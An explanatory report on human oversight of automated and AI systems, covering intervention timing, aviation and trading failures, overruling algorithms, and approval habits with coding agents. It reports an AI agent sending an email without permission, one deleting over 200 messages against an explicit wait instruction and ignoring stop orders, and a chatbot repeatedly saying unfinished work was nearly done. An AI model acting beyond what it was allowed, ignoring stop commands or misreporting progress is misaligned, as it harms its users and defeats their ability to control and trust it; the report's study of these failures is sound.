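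Participants' interventions were no more successful with TaskVM than with the other interface. The researchers counted an intervention as successful if the participant had made the required correction when the agent ran into trouble. With each interface, 12 of 35 interventions had succeeded at the first check and 18 of 35 by the end of the task. Yang and colleagues treat the equal rates as a check on the recordings, showing that neither interface gave people an easier chance to intervene, and not as evidence that TaskVM fails to improve real control.

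The rates are also too strange to be good evidence for anything. By the end of the task, 18 people had succeeded only with TaskVM, 18 only with the chat, one with neither and nobody with both. If success with the two interfaces were unrelated, about nine people should have succeeded with both. Yang and colleagues attribute the pattern to how individuals intervened, but people who are good at intervening should tend to succeed with both interfaces. It seems more likely that the tasks people received, or the order they did them in, largely decided who succeeded.

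The study shows that people's trust can rise by more than a point on a seven-point scale without any measured increase in how often their interventions work, but it doesn't show that better controls leave real control unchanged. Anyone who had looked only at the questionnaires would have concluded that participants had become better at correcting the agent.

A separate test with a live agent suggests that some of the control was real. When a task required restoring an earlier state, TaskVM succeeded in four of six trials. Two ordinary agent designs failed in all three and all five of their trials because they had no restore function. Six trials are very few, but a user who assumed that the rollback button always worked would have been wrong in two of them. In a set of harder tests, the only failure that remained unsolved also involved rollback. Yang and colleagues observed that rollback was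 the function people most wanted and the hardest to make reliable.

### An email sent without asking

Losing control at a particular moment seems to reduce trust even when the system does its job well. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students gave five everyday tasks to OpenClaw, an AI agent that can read files, run programs and send messages. They asked it to find a tuition deadline, write and send an email to a professor, compare internship offers, plan two days of work, and check which version of an assignment was ready to submit.

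Students trusted the agent least with the email task, rating their trust at 3.10 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.80 to 3.95 for the other four tasks. They also most wanted the agent to ask before acting on that task, with an average rating of 4.65, compared with 2.85 or less for the others. All 20 students mentioned that the agent had sent the email without asking them, and 18 said they wanted a preview. One student had told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought it should have stopped for a person to review the text.

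Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", which they define as regret that an agent did more than its user would have authorised, rather than that it made an error. They link it to actions that are irreversible and visible to other people. The assignment check had higher stakes, since a student could submit the wrong file for a grade, but it did not lower trust in the same way. In that task, the agent only recommended a file, which the student could look at before submitting.

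The explanation is plausible, but the students rated the email as the least successful of the five tasks, at 3.70 compared with 4.30 or more for the others. Some of the lost trust may be due to a mediocre email. The tasks also differed in other ways, as Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge, and no group of students used an agent that showed a preview. The study is good evidence that people want to approve such actions, but it can't show how much an approval step would raise their trust.

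It does suggest that people consider when they can intervene as well as whether they can. If nobody can undo an action, control is useful only before the agent acts. A preview gives the student a chance to catch a mistake in the email, but a stop button does nothing once the email has been sent. Her trust was lowest where she had no useful control left, as it should be under the decision rule.

The students' reactions also suggest that control does not simply replace trust. They rated the same agent within a session of about 45 minutes and did not conclude that it had become untrustworthy in general, since they were comfortable letting it search files and plan their week. A person may want the final decision about what goes out in her name even if her agent is reliable, and a better success rate would not satisfy that wish.

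### Felt control and real control

People may value controls even when they don't work. In *The Illusion of Control* (2018), Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues gave people settings for a social media feed, some of which worked while others behaved at random. People were more satisfied with the feed when it had settings, whether or not the settings worked. When the feed wasn't what they expected, they often blamed themselves, even when the settings were random. The experiment measured satisfaction rather than trust. It is also hard to tell whether a feed has followed one's settings, whereas a shop owner is more likely to find out that her bank ignored a cancellation, though perhaps only after the money has left her account.

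A general feeling of being capable can have a similar effect. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) followed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore through diaries, interviews and visits. Many felt that chatbots had made them more able to shape their own lives, and this feeling often outweighed even serious errors when they decided whether to keep using chatbots.

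One business owner asked a chatbot to make a presentation for investors and confirmed with it several times that the work was nearly finished. Ten hours before the meeting, it failed to produce anything, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using the chatbot because it had helped her with much more important things. Beacock and colleagues warn that this broad sense of capability, which they distinguish from a feeling of control over the technology, may not lead to lasting benefits. In this case, she could question and instruct the chatbot as often as she liked, but she had a presentation for the meeting only because she was able to make it herself.

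Control over an AI agent also depends on the agent's readiness to comply when someone tells it to stop or change course.

A person's trust is calibrated only if she has a realistic idea of how often her interventions would work. She can't get this from questionnaires about felt control, and she gets it very slowly from everyday experience. If the shop owner's agent makes one payment a week and gets 2% of them wrong, it will make about one wrong payment a year, so she would need years to find out whether she catches six in ten or one in ten. Because nearly every payment goes well, she may become more confident in the cancel button without ever having needed it. She would learn more by asking a colleague to slip ten harmless false payments into the agent's list over the next month, without telling her when, and then counting how many she had cancelled in time.

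## How quickly can a person take control when something goes wrong?

Drivers in simulators take back control of an automated car in about three seconds on average. People who first have to work out what is going wrong can take many minutes, and in some accidents they ran out of time. Likewise, the shop owner can cancel a wrong payment only if she intervenes before it becomes final.

### The five intervals of an intervention

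An intervention has five intervals. A person notices that something is wrong, understands what it is, decides what to do and acts, and then the system takes some time to respond. The intervention prevents the harm only if

noticing + understanding + deciding + acting + system's response < time until the harm cannot be undone

Suppose an AI agent is tidying a customer database and starts deleting the wrong records, at 10 a second.

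| Interval | What happens | Seconds | Records lost by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The user sees that the number of records is falling | 20 | 200 |
| Understanding | She finds that the agent is deleting current customers | 10 | 300 |
| Deciding | She chooses to stop the agent rather than correct it | 5 | 350 |
| Acting | She finds the stop button and presses it | 10 | 450 |
| System's response | The agent finishes its current batch and stops | 5 | 500 |

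She loses 500 records in 50 seconds, 200 of them before she notices anything. Noticing the problem in half the time would save 100 records, compared with 50 for finding the stop button in half the time.

Limiting the agent to one deletion a second would cut the loss to 50 records, but this assumes that she still notices after 20 seconds, when only 20 records have gone. If she notices only when 200 are missing, that takes 200 seconds and she loses 230 records in total. This is still less than half the original loss, but slow errors are easier to miss, so a speed limit works best with an alarm that goes off after the first few deletions.

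A person who has a working undo function loses nothing by responding slowly, provided she finds the mistake before the option to undo expires. If a database keeps deleted records for 30 days, she has 30 days to intervene instead of a few seconds. This is the main reason to treat reversible and irreversible actions differently.

When a system is deleting data by mistake, the harm grows a little every second, so a faster response always helps. A car heading for a stationary lorry does all its harm on impact, so reacting quickly may help the driver little if they still brake too late.

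### Takeover times in automated cars

The best measurements come from cars that drive themselves until they reach their limits and then need a person to take over. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. They measured the time from an alarm, or from the appearance of a hazard, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. This covers the first four intervals but not the car's response.

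The studies reported 520 average takeover times, one for each set of conditions. These ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and their mean was 2.72 seconds. A car at 120 kilometres an hour travels about 90 metres in 2.72 seconds.

The longest average takeover time came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Drivers generally take over more slowly when they are given more time. In an earlier review that Zhang and colleagues cite, drivers took 1.14 seconds on average when they had three seconds, and 3.04 seconds when they had seven. Drivers with time to spare check their mirrors or adjust their seats first, so a long takeover time doesn't mean that a driver couldn't have taken over sooner.

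Other conditions made a difference too:

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Alarm that drivers can only see, compared with one they can hear | 1.41 seconds longer |
| Using a handheld device | 1.33 seconds longer |
| Eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 seconds longer |
| No alarm | 0.58 seconds longer |
| Other traffic nearby | 0.49 seconds longer |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | 1.00 second shorter |

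The figures for visual alarms, closed eyes and traffic each come from five or fewer studies. Age had no clear effect. Tasks that occupied drivers' eyes slowed their takeovers, while listening and mentally demanding tasks made no significant difference. *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers' takeover time*, a newer meta-analysis of 42 papers, sorts such tasks by whether their demands are visual, auditory, physical or mental.

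Zhang and colleagues also mention an experiment in which drivers took longer to move their arms from another task to the controls than to perceive and process the alarm. Drivers can understand what is needed this quickly because the alarm signals that they should step in, and they already know what a steering wheel does.

People would probably respond more slowly on the road than these averages suggest. Nearly all of the 129 studies used simulators, and 92 tested the same people under several conditions, which gave them practice. The averages also leave out drivers who never responded. Crashes depend on the slowest responses rather than the average one, so Zhang and colleagues warned against using their results to decide how much time is safe.

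Drivers can also take the controls before they are ready to drive safely. Some responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. An earlier review of 11 studies concluded that a fully distracted driver needs at least seven seconds to take over successfully, more than twice the average takeover time. Zhang and colleagues recommended giving drivers more time, for example with longer-range sensors, rather than trying to make them react faster.

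### Why automation leaves people the hardest cases

The drivers in these experiments mostly knew how to drive by hand. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge asked what happens to people who no longer get much practice. Her examples came mainly from factories and power plants, where operators watched automatic controls and took over when something went wrong.

Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate, which tend to be easy and predictable, and leave the rest to the operator. The operator has less to do, but the remaining tasks are harder and arrive without warning, when the plant is already behaving abnormally.

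An operator's skills fade without use. Bainbridge noted that an experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct repeatedly. After a long period of only monitoring, the experienced operator may overshoot too. If the temperature then swings up and down, it is hard to tell whether the plant is faulty or the operator has turned a valve too far.

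Knowledge fades in a similar way, because people recall best what they use often. Operators also need an up-to-date picture of the plant. Bainbridge observed that people who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over within seconds has no time to build that picture.

People can't ensure a quick takeover just by watching more carefully. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making them write down readings doesn't help much, since people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic controls can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until they no longer can, which leaves the operator less time to respond once the fault becomes visible.

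People take longer to notice a problem when their attention has wandered, longer to understand it when they lack a current picture of the situation, and longer to act when they have lost skill. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's recommendation against other evidence, can further delay noticing the problem.

Bainbridge based her argument on other people's research, not on an experiment that tested all of it. Some later evidence fits her argument. Operators of the simulated milk plant monitored its automation less as they trusted it more, and drivers took over about a second faster the second time. But the second takeover usually came within the same experiment, so the improvement shows that practice helps, not how quickly people lose the skill over months or years.

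The argument applies less to a person who only has to press a stop button, because that takes almost no skill. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever shutting down is simple and cheap. People can handle a failure if they have several minutes to work out what is happening. If a failure develops within a few seconds, the response has to be automatic. If engineers can't make that response reliable and the consequences would be unacceptable, they should not build the plant.

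An aircraft in flight is harder to deal with, because nobody can simply switch it off. For such cases, Bainbridge suggested that operators practise a few responses in a realistic simulator until these become automatic, so that they have time to think. She added that operators of the most successful systems may need the most training, since they get the least practice at work.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

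Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAXs, and both crews struggled for minutes with software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System). MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the stabilizer, the horizontal surface at the tail, when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was flying at too steep an angle to the oncoming air.

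The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by majority staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, reports that a Boeing engineer asked about this in December 2015, before the aircraft entered service. On both flights that crashed, the sensor gave a false reading and MCAS wrongly pushed the nose down.

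Pilots were largely unaware that MCAS existed, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020). Indonesian investigators found that Boeing had left it out of the manuals and training, which made it harder for the Lion Air crew to diagnose the problem (Anchorage Daily News, *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 Max design certification*, 2019).

Boeing had nevertheless relied on pilots to respond almost at once. The committee puts the response time assumed in federal guidelines at four seconds, while the Los Angeles Times, in *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019), puts it at three, citing the Indonesian report. The extra second may be for noticing the fault. A Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator and described the result as "catastrophic". CBS News reported that the data went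 back to 2012 and that six internal Boeing reports mentioned the result, but that Boeing never told its customers or the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certified the aircraft.

This assumption also helped to justify a design that made a fault more likely. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) explains in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) that Boeing expected pilots to respond in time and therefore classified an unintended activation of MCAS as "major", a less serious category than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The House committee's staff found that this rating did not require backup features such as a second sensor.

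The fault was easier to understand in Boeing's simulator tests than in the air, because the tests reproduced the movement of the stabilizer but not the faulty sensor that caused it. The test pilots had only one problem to recognise. On the real flights, the sensor also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the captain's and first officer's airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The crews had to work out which of several alarms mattered most.

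A faster first reaction would not have been enough to save the Lion Air flight. The crew countered the first nose-down movement with switches on the control wheels, which could stop or reverse MCAS at any time. But if the sensor still showed too steep an angle, MCAS started again five seconds after the pilots released the switches. The NTSB counted more than 20 further activations in about six minutes. The crew kept countering them, but did not fully counter the last few.

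The crew's corrections didn't last because MCAS could still move the stabilizer. To stop it for good, they had to use a different pair of switches, which cut power to the stabilizer's motor. This was part of the procedure for a "runaway stabilizer", and Boeing expected pilots to recognise continuous nose-down movement as that problem. But MCAS moved the stabilizer in bursts, which probably made the problem harder to recognise.

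A different crew had taken control on the same aircraft's previous flight. After several activations, they noticed the automatic movement, and the captain cut the power to the stabilizer with the cutout switches. He turned it back on, saw the problem return almost immediately, and cut it again. The crew then adjusted the stabilizer by hand until they landed. But they did not record the stick shaker or the runaway stabilizer procedure in the aircraft's log, so the next crew had to work out the problem without that information. Indonesian investigators listed this omission as a contributing factor, along with weaknesses in the second crew's flying and communication, according to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives.

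By the time of the Ethiopian flight, the FAA had told pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off. The captain made his first, partial correction about 12 seconds after the stabilizer began to move, three times as long as the guidelines assumed. After a second activation, the crew cut the power, but the nose was still pointing too far down, and the switches had also disabled the electric controls that could have raised it quickly. The pilots had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level.

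The flight recorder shows two brief electric adjustments about 32 seconds before impact, so someone had apparently turned the power back on. Five seconds later, MCAS activated again and the aircraft dived. The crew had found the right control to stop the fault, but using it did not reverse the fault's effects, and it also disabled the easiest way to reverse them.

Boeing had also received a warning about repeated activation. In June 2016, a test pilot found that MCAS was countering his attempts to adjust the aircraft, and an engineer recommended investigating further. Boeing's experts decided against a redesign because they believed crews could manage with familiar techniques. Boeing changed MCAS after the crashes. According to the company's statement in Flightradar24's *Indonesian investigators release final Lion Air 610 crash report*, the system now compares both sensors, activates only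 once per false reading, and never pushes harder than pilots can counter with the control column. These changes give pilots more time and make their corrections last, which is more dependable than requiring them to react within four seconds.

### Knight Capital

A broker can disconnect a faulty trading system without putting anyone in physical danger. Even so, Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, took 45 minutes to stop one on 1 August 2012 and lost more than $460 million, according to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight settled the case for $12 million without admitting or denying the findings.

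The system split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. It still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that stopped this function once it had filled a customer's order, and didn't retest the function. In July 2012, a technician installed new software on seven of the system's eight servers but missed the eighth. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on the old function, so when orders with that setting reached the eighth server, the old function ran and kept buying and selling without stopping.

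The system had 212 customer orders to fill but made about four million trades, nearly 1,500 a second. Even if someone had completed all five intervals in 50 seconds, as in the database example, the system would have made about 74,000 trades by then.

Knight could have noticed the problem before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and described an error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. When the market opened, senior staff saw unusually large holdings building up in one of the firm's accounts, so they knew early on that something was wrong.

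Staff seem to have spent most of the 45 minutes trying to understand the problem. The account held positions from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the new ones came from. Their main monitoring tool didn't show the limits for each account. During heavy trading, when staff most needed it, the tool also fell behind and gave inaccurate reports.

They tried to repair the system while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new software from the seven servers that had it, which seemed reasonable because the trouble had started just after it was installed. But those servers were working correctly, and removing the software activated the old function on them as well, making the problem worse.

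Knight's staff could tell that the system was making unwanted trades without knowing why. They could have disconnected it early and left most of the work of understanding the fault until later. Losses averaged about $10 million a minute, so stopping after five minutes would have limited them to around $50 million at that rate.

Stopping would also have interrupted genuine customer orders, and an employee who disconnected a major broker over a false alarm might have had to justify the decision. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures for staff to follow in such an incident and needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. With a rule made in advance, staff would not have had to weigh the risks of stopping against those of waiting while the losses mounted.

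An automatic limit would have been better still. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. The firm ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions. It knew how to build automatic shutdowns, because it already used them for some strategies in one trading group.

### The OpenClaw agent that deleted a researcher's email

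In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, knew an AI agent was deleting her email but couldn't stop it. The agent was OpenClaw, the same one that had sent students' emails without asking. Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots in which she repeatedly ordered the agent to stop.

Yue had asked the agent to suggest which messages to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". It deleted more than 200 messages anyway, according to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026). The orders she sent from her phone had no effect, so she ran to the computer where the agent was running. A screenshot in International Business Times UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* shows her telling the agent afterwards that it had stopped only when she killed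 all the processes on that machine.

These reports rest on Yue's own posts and screenshots. They are good evidence that the agent deleted her messages and didn't obey her, since she was there and had little to gain from an embarrassing story. The cause is less certain. Yue thought that her large inbox had filled the agent's context window, the limited amount of text a language model can consider at once, and that the agent lost her instruction to wait when it compressed earlier text to make room, a process called compaction. But Windows Central, in *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, quotes her as saying she had tried to delete every instruction telling the agent to be proactive, and might have missed one.

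If her explanation is right, the agent's only restriction was a sentence in its working memory, and the restriction disappeared with the sentence. The KAoS framework, by contrast, set policies that agents had to obey. An email account that lets an agent read and label messages but not delete them would give similar protection, because the limit wouldn't depend on the agent's memory.

Her stop orders had a related weakness, because they were messages that worked only if the agent read and followed them. She could kill the processes without the agent's cooperation, but only from the computer. Most of the delay therefore came in the last two intervals, acting and the system's response. Noticing the deletions sooner would have helped very little unless she had been at the computer.

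Yue had tried the agent for weeks on a small test inbox, where it worked well enough to earn her trust. That was some evidence of its competence with a few messages, but not of how it would behave with many. She could also have tested whether it stopped when she told it to from her phone. Even that test might have misled her, because an agent that stops promptly in a small inbox may not do so halfway through a large one. To find out, she would have needed to copy a few thousand messages into the test inbox, let the agent start deleting them, and time how long it took to stop after she told it to.

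## Do human overseers overrule the right decisions?

Human overseers catch errors, especially when they know something the system doesn't. But many also overrule correct decisions so often that the results would be better without them, as was true of nine in ten bail judges in one American city. People who supervise AI coding agents tend to have the opposite problem and approve almost everything.

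### The arithmetic of overruling

An overseer can err by letting a wrong decision stand (a miss) or by overruling a correct one (a false alarm). *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, therefore treats monitoring as signal detection, in which a person looks for cues that something is wrong.

Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 50 wrong. An overseer who reviews them all catches 60% of the errors and overrules 4% of the correct decisions. She fixes 30 errors but adds 38 new ones (4% of 950), so the total rises from 50 to 58. The total rises even though she is 15 times as likely to overrule a wrong decision as a correct one, because there are 19 times as many correct decisions.

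Her overrides reduce the number of errors only if

share of errors caught ÷ share of correct decisions overruled > number of correct decisions ÷ number of errors

This is the same as requiring more than half of her overrides to be right. In the example, 30 of 68 are.

The requirement gets harder to meet as systems improve. If the system makes only 10 errors in 1,000 decisions, the same overseer fixes six and adds about 40. To break even, she would have to be 99 times as likely to overrule a wrong decision as a correct one.

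She could also get better results by overruling less readily, without getting better at recognising errors. The table shows three cases in which she is equally able to tell right decisions from wrong ones but differs in how readily she overrules. It assumes, as is standard in signal detection theory, that her suspicion follows two overlapping bell curves, one for correct decisions and one for wrong ones.

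| Overseer | Errors caught, of 50 | Correct decisions overruled, of 950 | Errors at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Reluctant to overrule | 19 | 10 | 41 |
| As in the example | 30 | 38 | 58 |
| Quick to overrule | 38 | 95 | 107 |

Counting errors this way treats them all as equally bad. Suppose that all 1,000 decisions are stopped benefit payments, and that leaving a wrongful stop in place does five times as much harm as paying someone who isn't entitled to the money. Without an overseer, the harm is 50 × 5 = 250. With the overseer in the example, it is 20 × 5 + 38 = 138, so she is well worth having and does better than either of the other two.

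A log of overrides doesn't show which ones were right, so an agency can't use it to tell which of these overseers it employs. Researchers have had to find situations where they could determine whether an override was right.

### Child welfare screeners in Allegheny County

The most encouraging evidence comes from a software fault at a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each case from 1 to 20 for the risk that the children will later be removed from home or be the subject of another call. If the predicted risk of removal was very high, the tool marked the case for mandatory investigation, and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to close it. For some time, the fault caused scores to be calculated from wrong inputs, often zeros where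 the records held something else.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores that the screeners should have seen and compared them with the screeners' decisions. Their data covered 11,802 calls. The screeners took the tool into account, since the share of the highest-risk cases they investigated rose from 58% to 71% after it arrived. But they did not follow it blindly. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, and about 30% of the rest.

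The social workers who then visited the families mostly confirmed the screeners' judgment. They opened a case for more than half of the families with scores that were too low, compared with 15% of the other families in that range.

Screeners did less well with scores that were too high. They closed 34% of all the cases the tool had marked as mandatory and 43% of those it had marked only because of the fault, which is weak error detection. However, closing a correctly marked case isn't necessarily a mistake, because screeners also have to consider things the score doesn't cover, such as what the caller said and whether someone has investigated the family recently.

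De-Arteaga and colleagues suggested several reasons why the screeners caught as much as they did. The screeners could look up the original records, which held the correct information, and they had learned the job without a score. The tool also gave them a number with no explanation, which may have kept them reading the files. The study used past decisions, so it can't show which of these reasons mattered. Screeners hired after the tool was introduced may not do as well.

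This kind of fault is also relatively easy for a person to catch, because the right figure was available on another screen. If the model had used correct records but given too much weight to an old arrest, no record would have contradicted it. The study also didn't test whether screeners who could override the tool did better than a correctly working tool would have done alone.

### Bail judges

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies bail judges in a large city in the eastern United States, who decide whether to release defendants before trial. An algorithm predicts each defendant's risk of misconduct (missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime) and recommends release or detention. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, according to NBER's summary of the research,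 *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024).

A judge may override the algorithm often just because she is more lenient than its cut-off. To separate leniency from skill, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge releases 70 of 100 defendants, the algorithm releases the 70 with the lowest risk scores. If the judge's 70 commit more misconduct than the algorithm's 70, her disagreements with the algorithm made her decisions worse.

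Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. But cases reach judges more or less at random, so different judges see similar defendants. The researchers used the behaviour of defendants released by lenient judges to estimate how those detained by stricter judges would have behaved.

On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, compared with the algorithm alone. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides by tossing a coin.

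The other 10% did better than the algorithm. They had about as many years of experience as the rest, although far fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. They overrode the algorithm about as often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so counting overrides would not have identified them. Unlike the rest, they seem to have used relevant information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and a defendant's finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime.

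The study measures skill only by defendants' misconduct, so a judge who released a mother for her children's sake would look unskilled. This is a limited problem here because the law allows these judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, and the results were similar across defendants of different races, ages and education levels.

Angelova and colleagues cite similar findings from other fields. Hiring managers who more often overrode a recommendation ended up with worse employees, and when doctors departed from guidelines on a common heart condition, most of their departures had no measurable justification. In another study, doctors and their close relatives were less likely to follow guidelines on medication, perhaps because they knew more about it.

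The results on judges and screeners are compatible. The screeners could see records that contradicted the score, and the best judges knew things about defendants that the algorithm didn't. Most judges could have learned the same things, so an overseer needs access to extra information and also has to know which parts of it are relevant.

### People and AI together, compared with either alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments that measured the performance of people, AI and the two together. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The combination did better than that baseline when people were stronger than the AI, and worse when the AI was stronger. We would expect this from the detector arithmetic,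 since a stronger system leaves people fewer errors to catch and more correct decisions to overrule by mistake.

Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. The same researchers have since analysed studies of generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the results. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than whichever was better, the people alone or the AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations (0.18 to 0.52). The estimates from the two analyses are too uncertain to show that this shortfall has grown, but it has evidently persisted with better models.

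"The better of the two" is a demanding standard because researchers identify it after seeing the results, while an office has to choose between people and AI in advance. The experiments also cover many kinds of collaboration, from writing to diagnosis, not just the review of finished decisions. Combinations did better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, but Vaccaro and colleagues treat this division of work as a possible cause that still needs testing.

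### Automation bias

Overseers also let errors through, and automation bias is one of the main reasons. De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it, from errors of commission, in which she acts on a bad recommendation despite evidence against it. For example, an official makes an error of omission when she never opens an unflagged file that contains an obvious mistake, and an error of commission when she stops a payment on the system's advice although a payslip in the file shows the advice is wrong.

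*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) reviews research that links automation bias to complex tasks, time pressure, and people's experience and confidence. It reports that attempts to reduce the bias by training overseers, or by showing them how confident the system is, have had inconsistent effects.

Algorithm aversion, unlike automation bias, leads people to overrule too much. Researchers have mostly studied automation bias in tasks such as flying and medical diagnosis, where there is a fact to discover, and algorithm aversion in predictions of what someone will do, which nobody can check at the time. This difference may help explain why bail judges overrule so freely.

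People can also follow a recommendation for reasons other than inattention. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases with and without an explicit recommendation to the judge. Lenient recommendations raised the number of lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Albright argues that recommendations change the consequences a judge faces for a decision. Presumably a judge takes less blame for a release that the algorithm supported.

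Some studies have found less automation bias among people who have to answer for their decisions, but this depends on what they answer for. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024), judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the judges' re-election, and returned to normal soon afterwards. Defendants' misconduct hardly changed. The judges were probably protecting themselves from a damaging news story rather than checking each case more carefully.

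### Approvals and interruptions with coding agents

A coding agent can ask its user for more decisions in an afternoon than a bail judge makes in a week. Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic, writes and runs software. Until recently, it asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that in late 2025 and early 2026, users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

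Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. People with about 10 sessions' experience interrupted it in 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of the agent's work), and more experienced users did so in about 9%. Anthropic suggests that, with experience, people stop checking every action and watch the agent, stepping in when something goes wrong.

That is plausible, but other explanations fit too. As Anthropic acknowledges, some users may have just adjusted a default setting to their preference, and experienced users may give the agent harder tasks that need more steering. Users who distrusted the agent may also have quit long before their 750th session, leaving an experienced group made up mostly of people who trusted it all along. Software is unusually easy to test, so people may not supervise agents this way in other fields.

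Users who let an agent approve its own actions are relying on it, but the figures don't show how much they trust it. Users don't catch an error every time they interrupt, either. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, they supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% and reacted to an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. In others, they already had what they needed or had changed their minds. Users who approve each action can also reject a bad one without interrupting, so some of the extra interruptions under automatic approval may simply replace rejections.

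Anthropic's staff intervened 3.3 times per session in December 2025, down from 5.4 in August, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Fewer interventions may therefore be a good or bad sign, depending on how many errors there were to catch.

To judge whether users' reliance is justified, we need to know which of the agent's actions were wrong and how many of the wrong actions users stopped. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. This could be reasonable, since most requests are harmless, so the company had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding exercise and, partway through, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

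The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, which probably made them less careful. The testers who clicked fastest may also have got through the most requests, so fatigue may not explain the whole decline. And Anthropic published the result to support a product change that, since August 2026, has replaced manual approval with an automated check by default for most users. But even if people working on their own code are three times as vigilant, they would still miss most dangerous commands.

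They also have little reason to be so permissive. Rejecting a harmless command delays the user by a few seconds, because the agent can try another way, while approving a dangerous one could delete a database. A good overseer would therefore reject many harmless commands to catch one dangerous one.

Users reject plans much more often, turning down 39% of those the agent proposes before starting work. A rejected plan isn't necessarily bad, so this rate doesn't measure accuracy, but it suggests that people pay attention when an agent asks them one substantial question rather than 50 small ones.

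### When the system is better than its overseer

A developer tester can recognise a dangerous command if she reads it, but other overseers may be unable to tell that a decision is wrong however carefully they look. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* points out the irony that organisations often introduce a system to overcome the flaws of human experts and then make the same experts its overseers.

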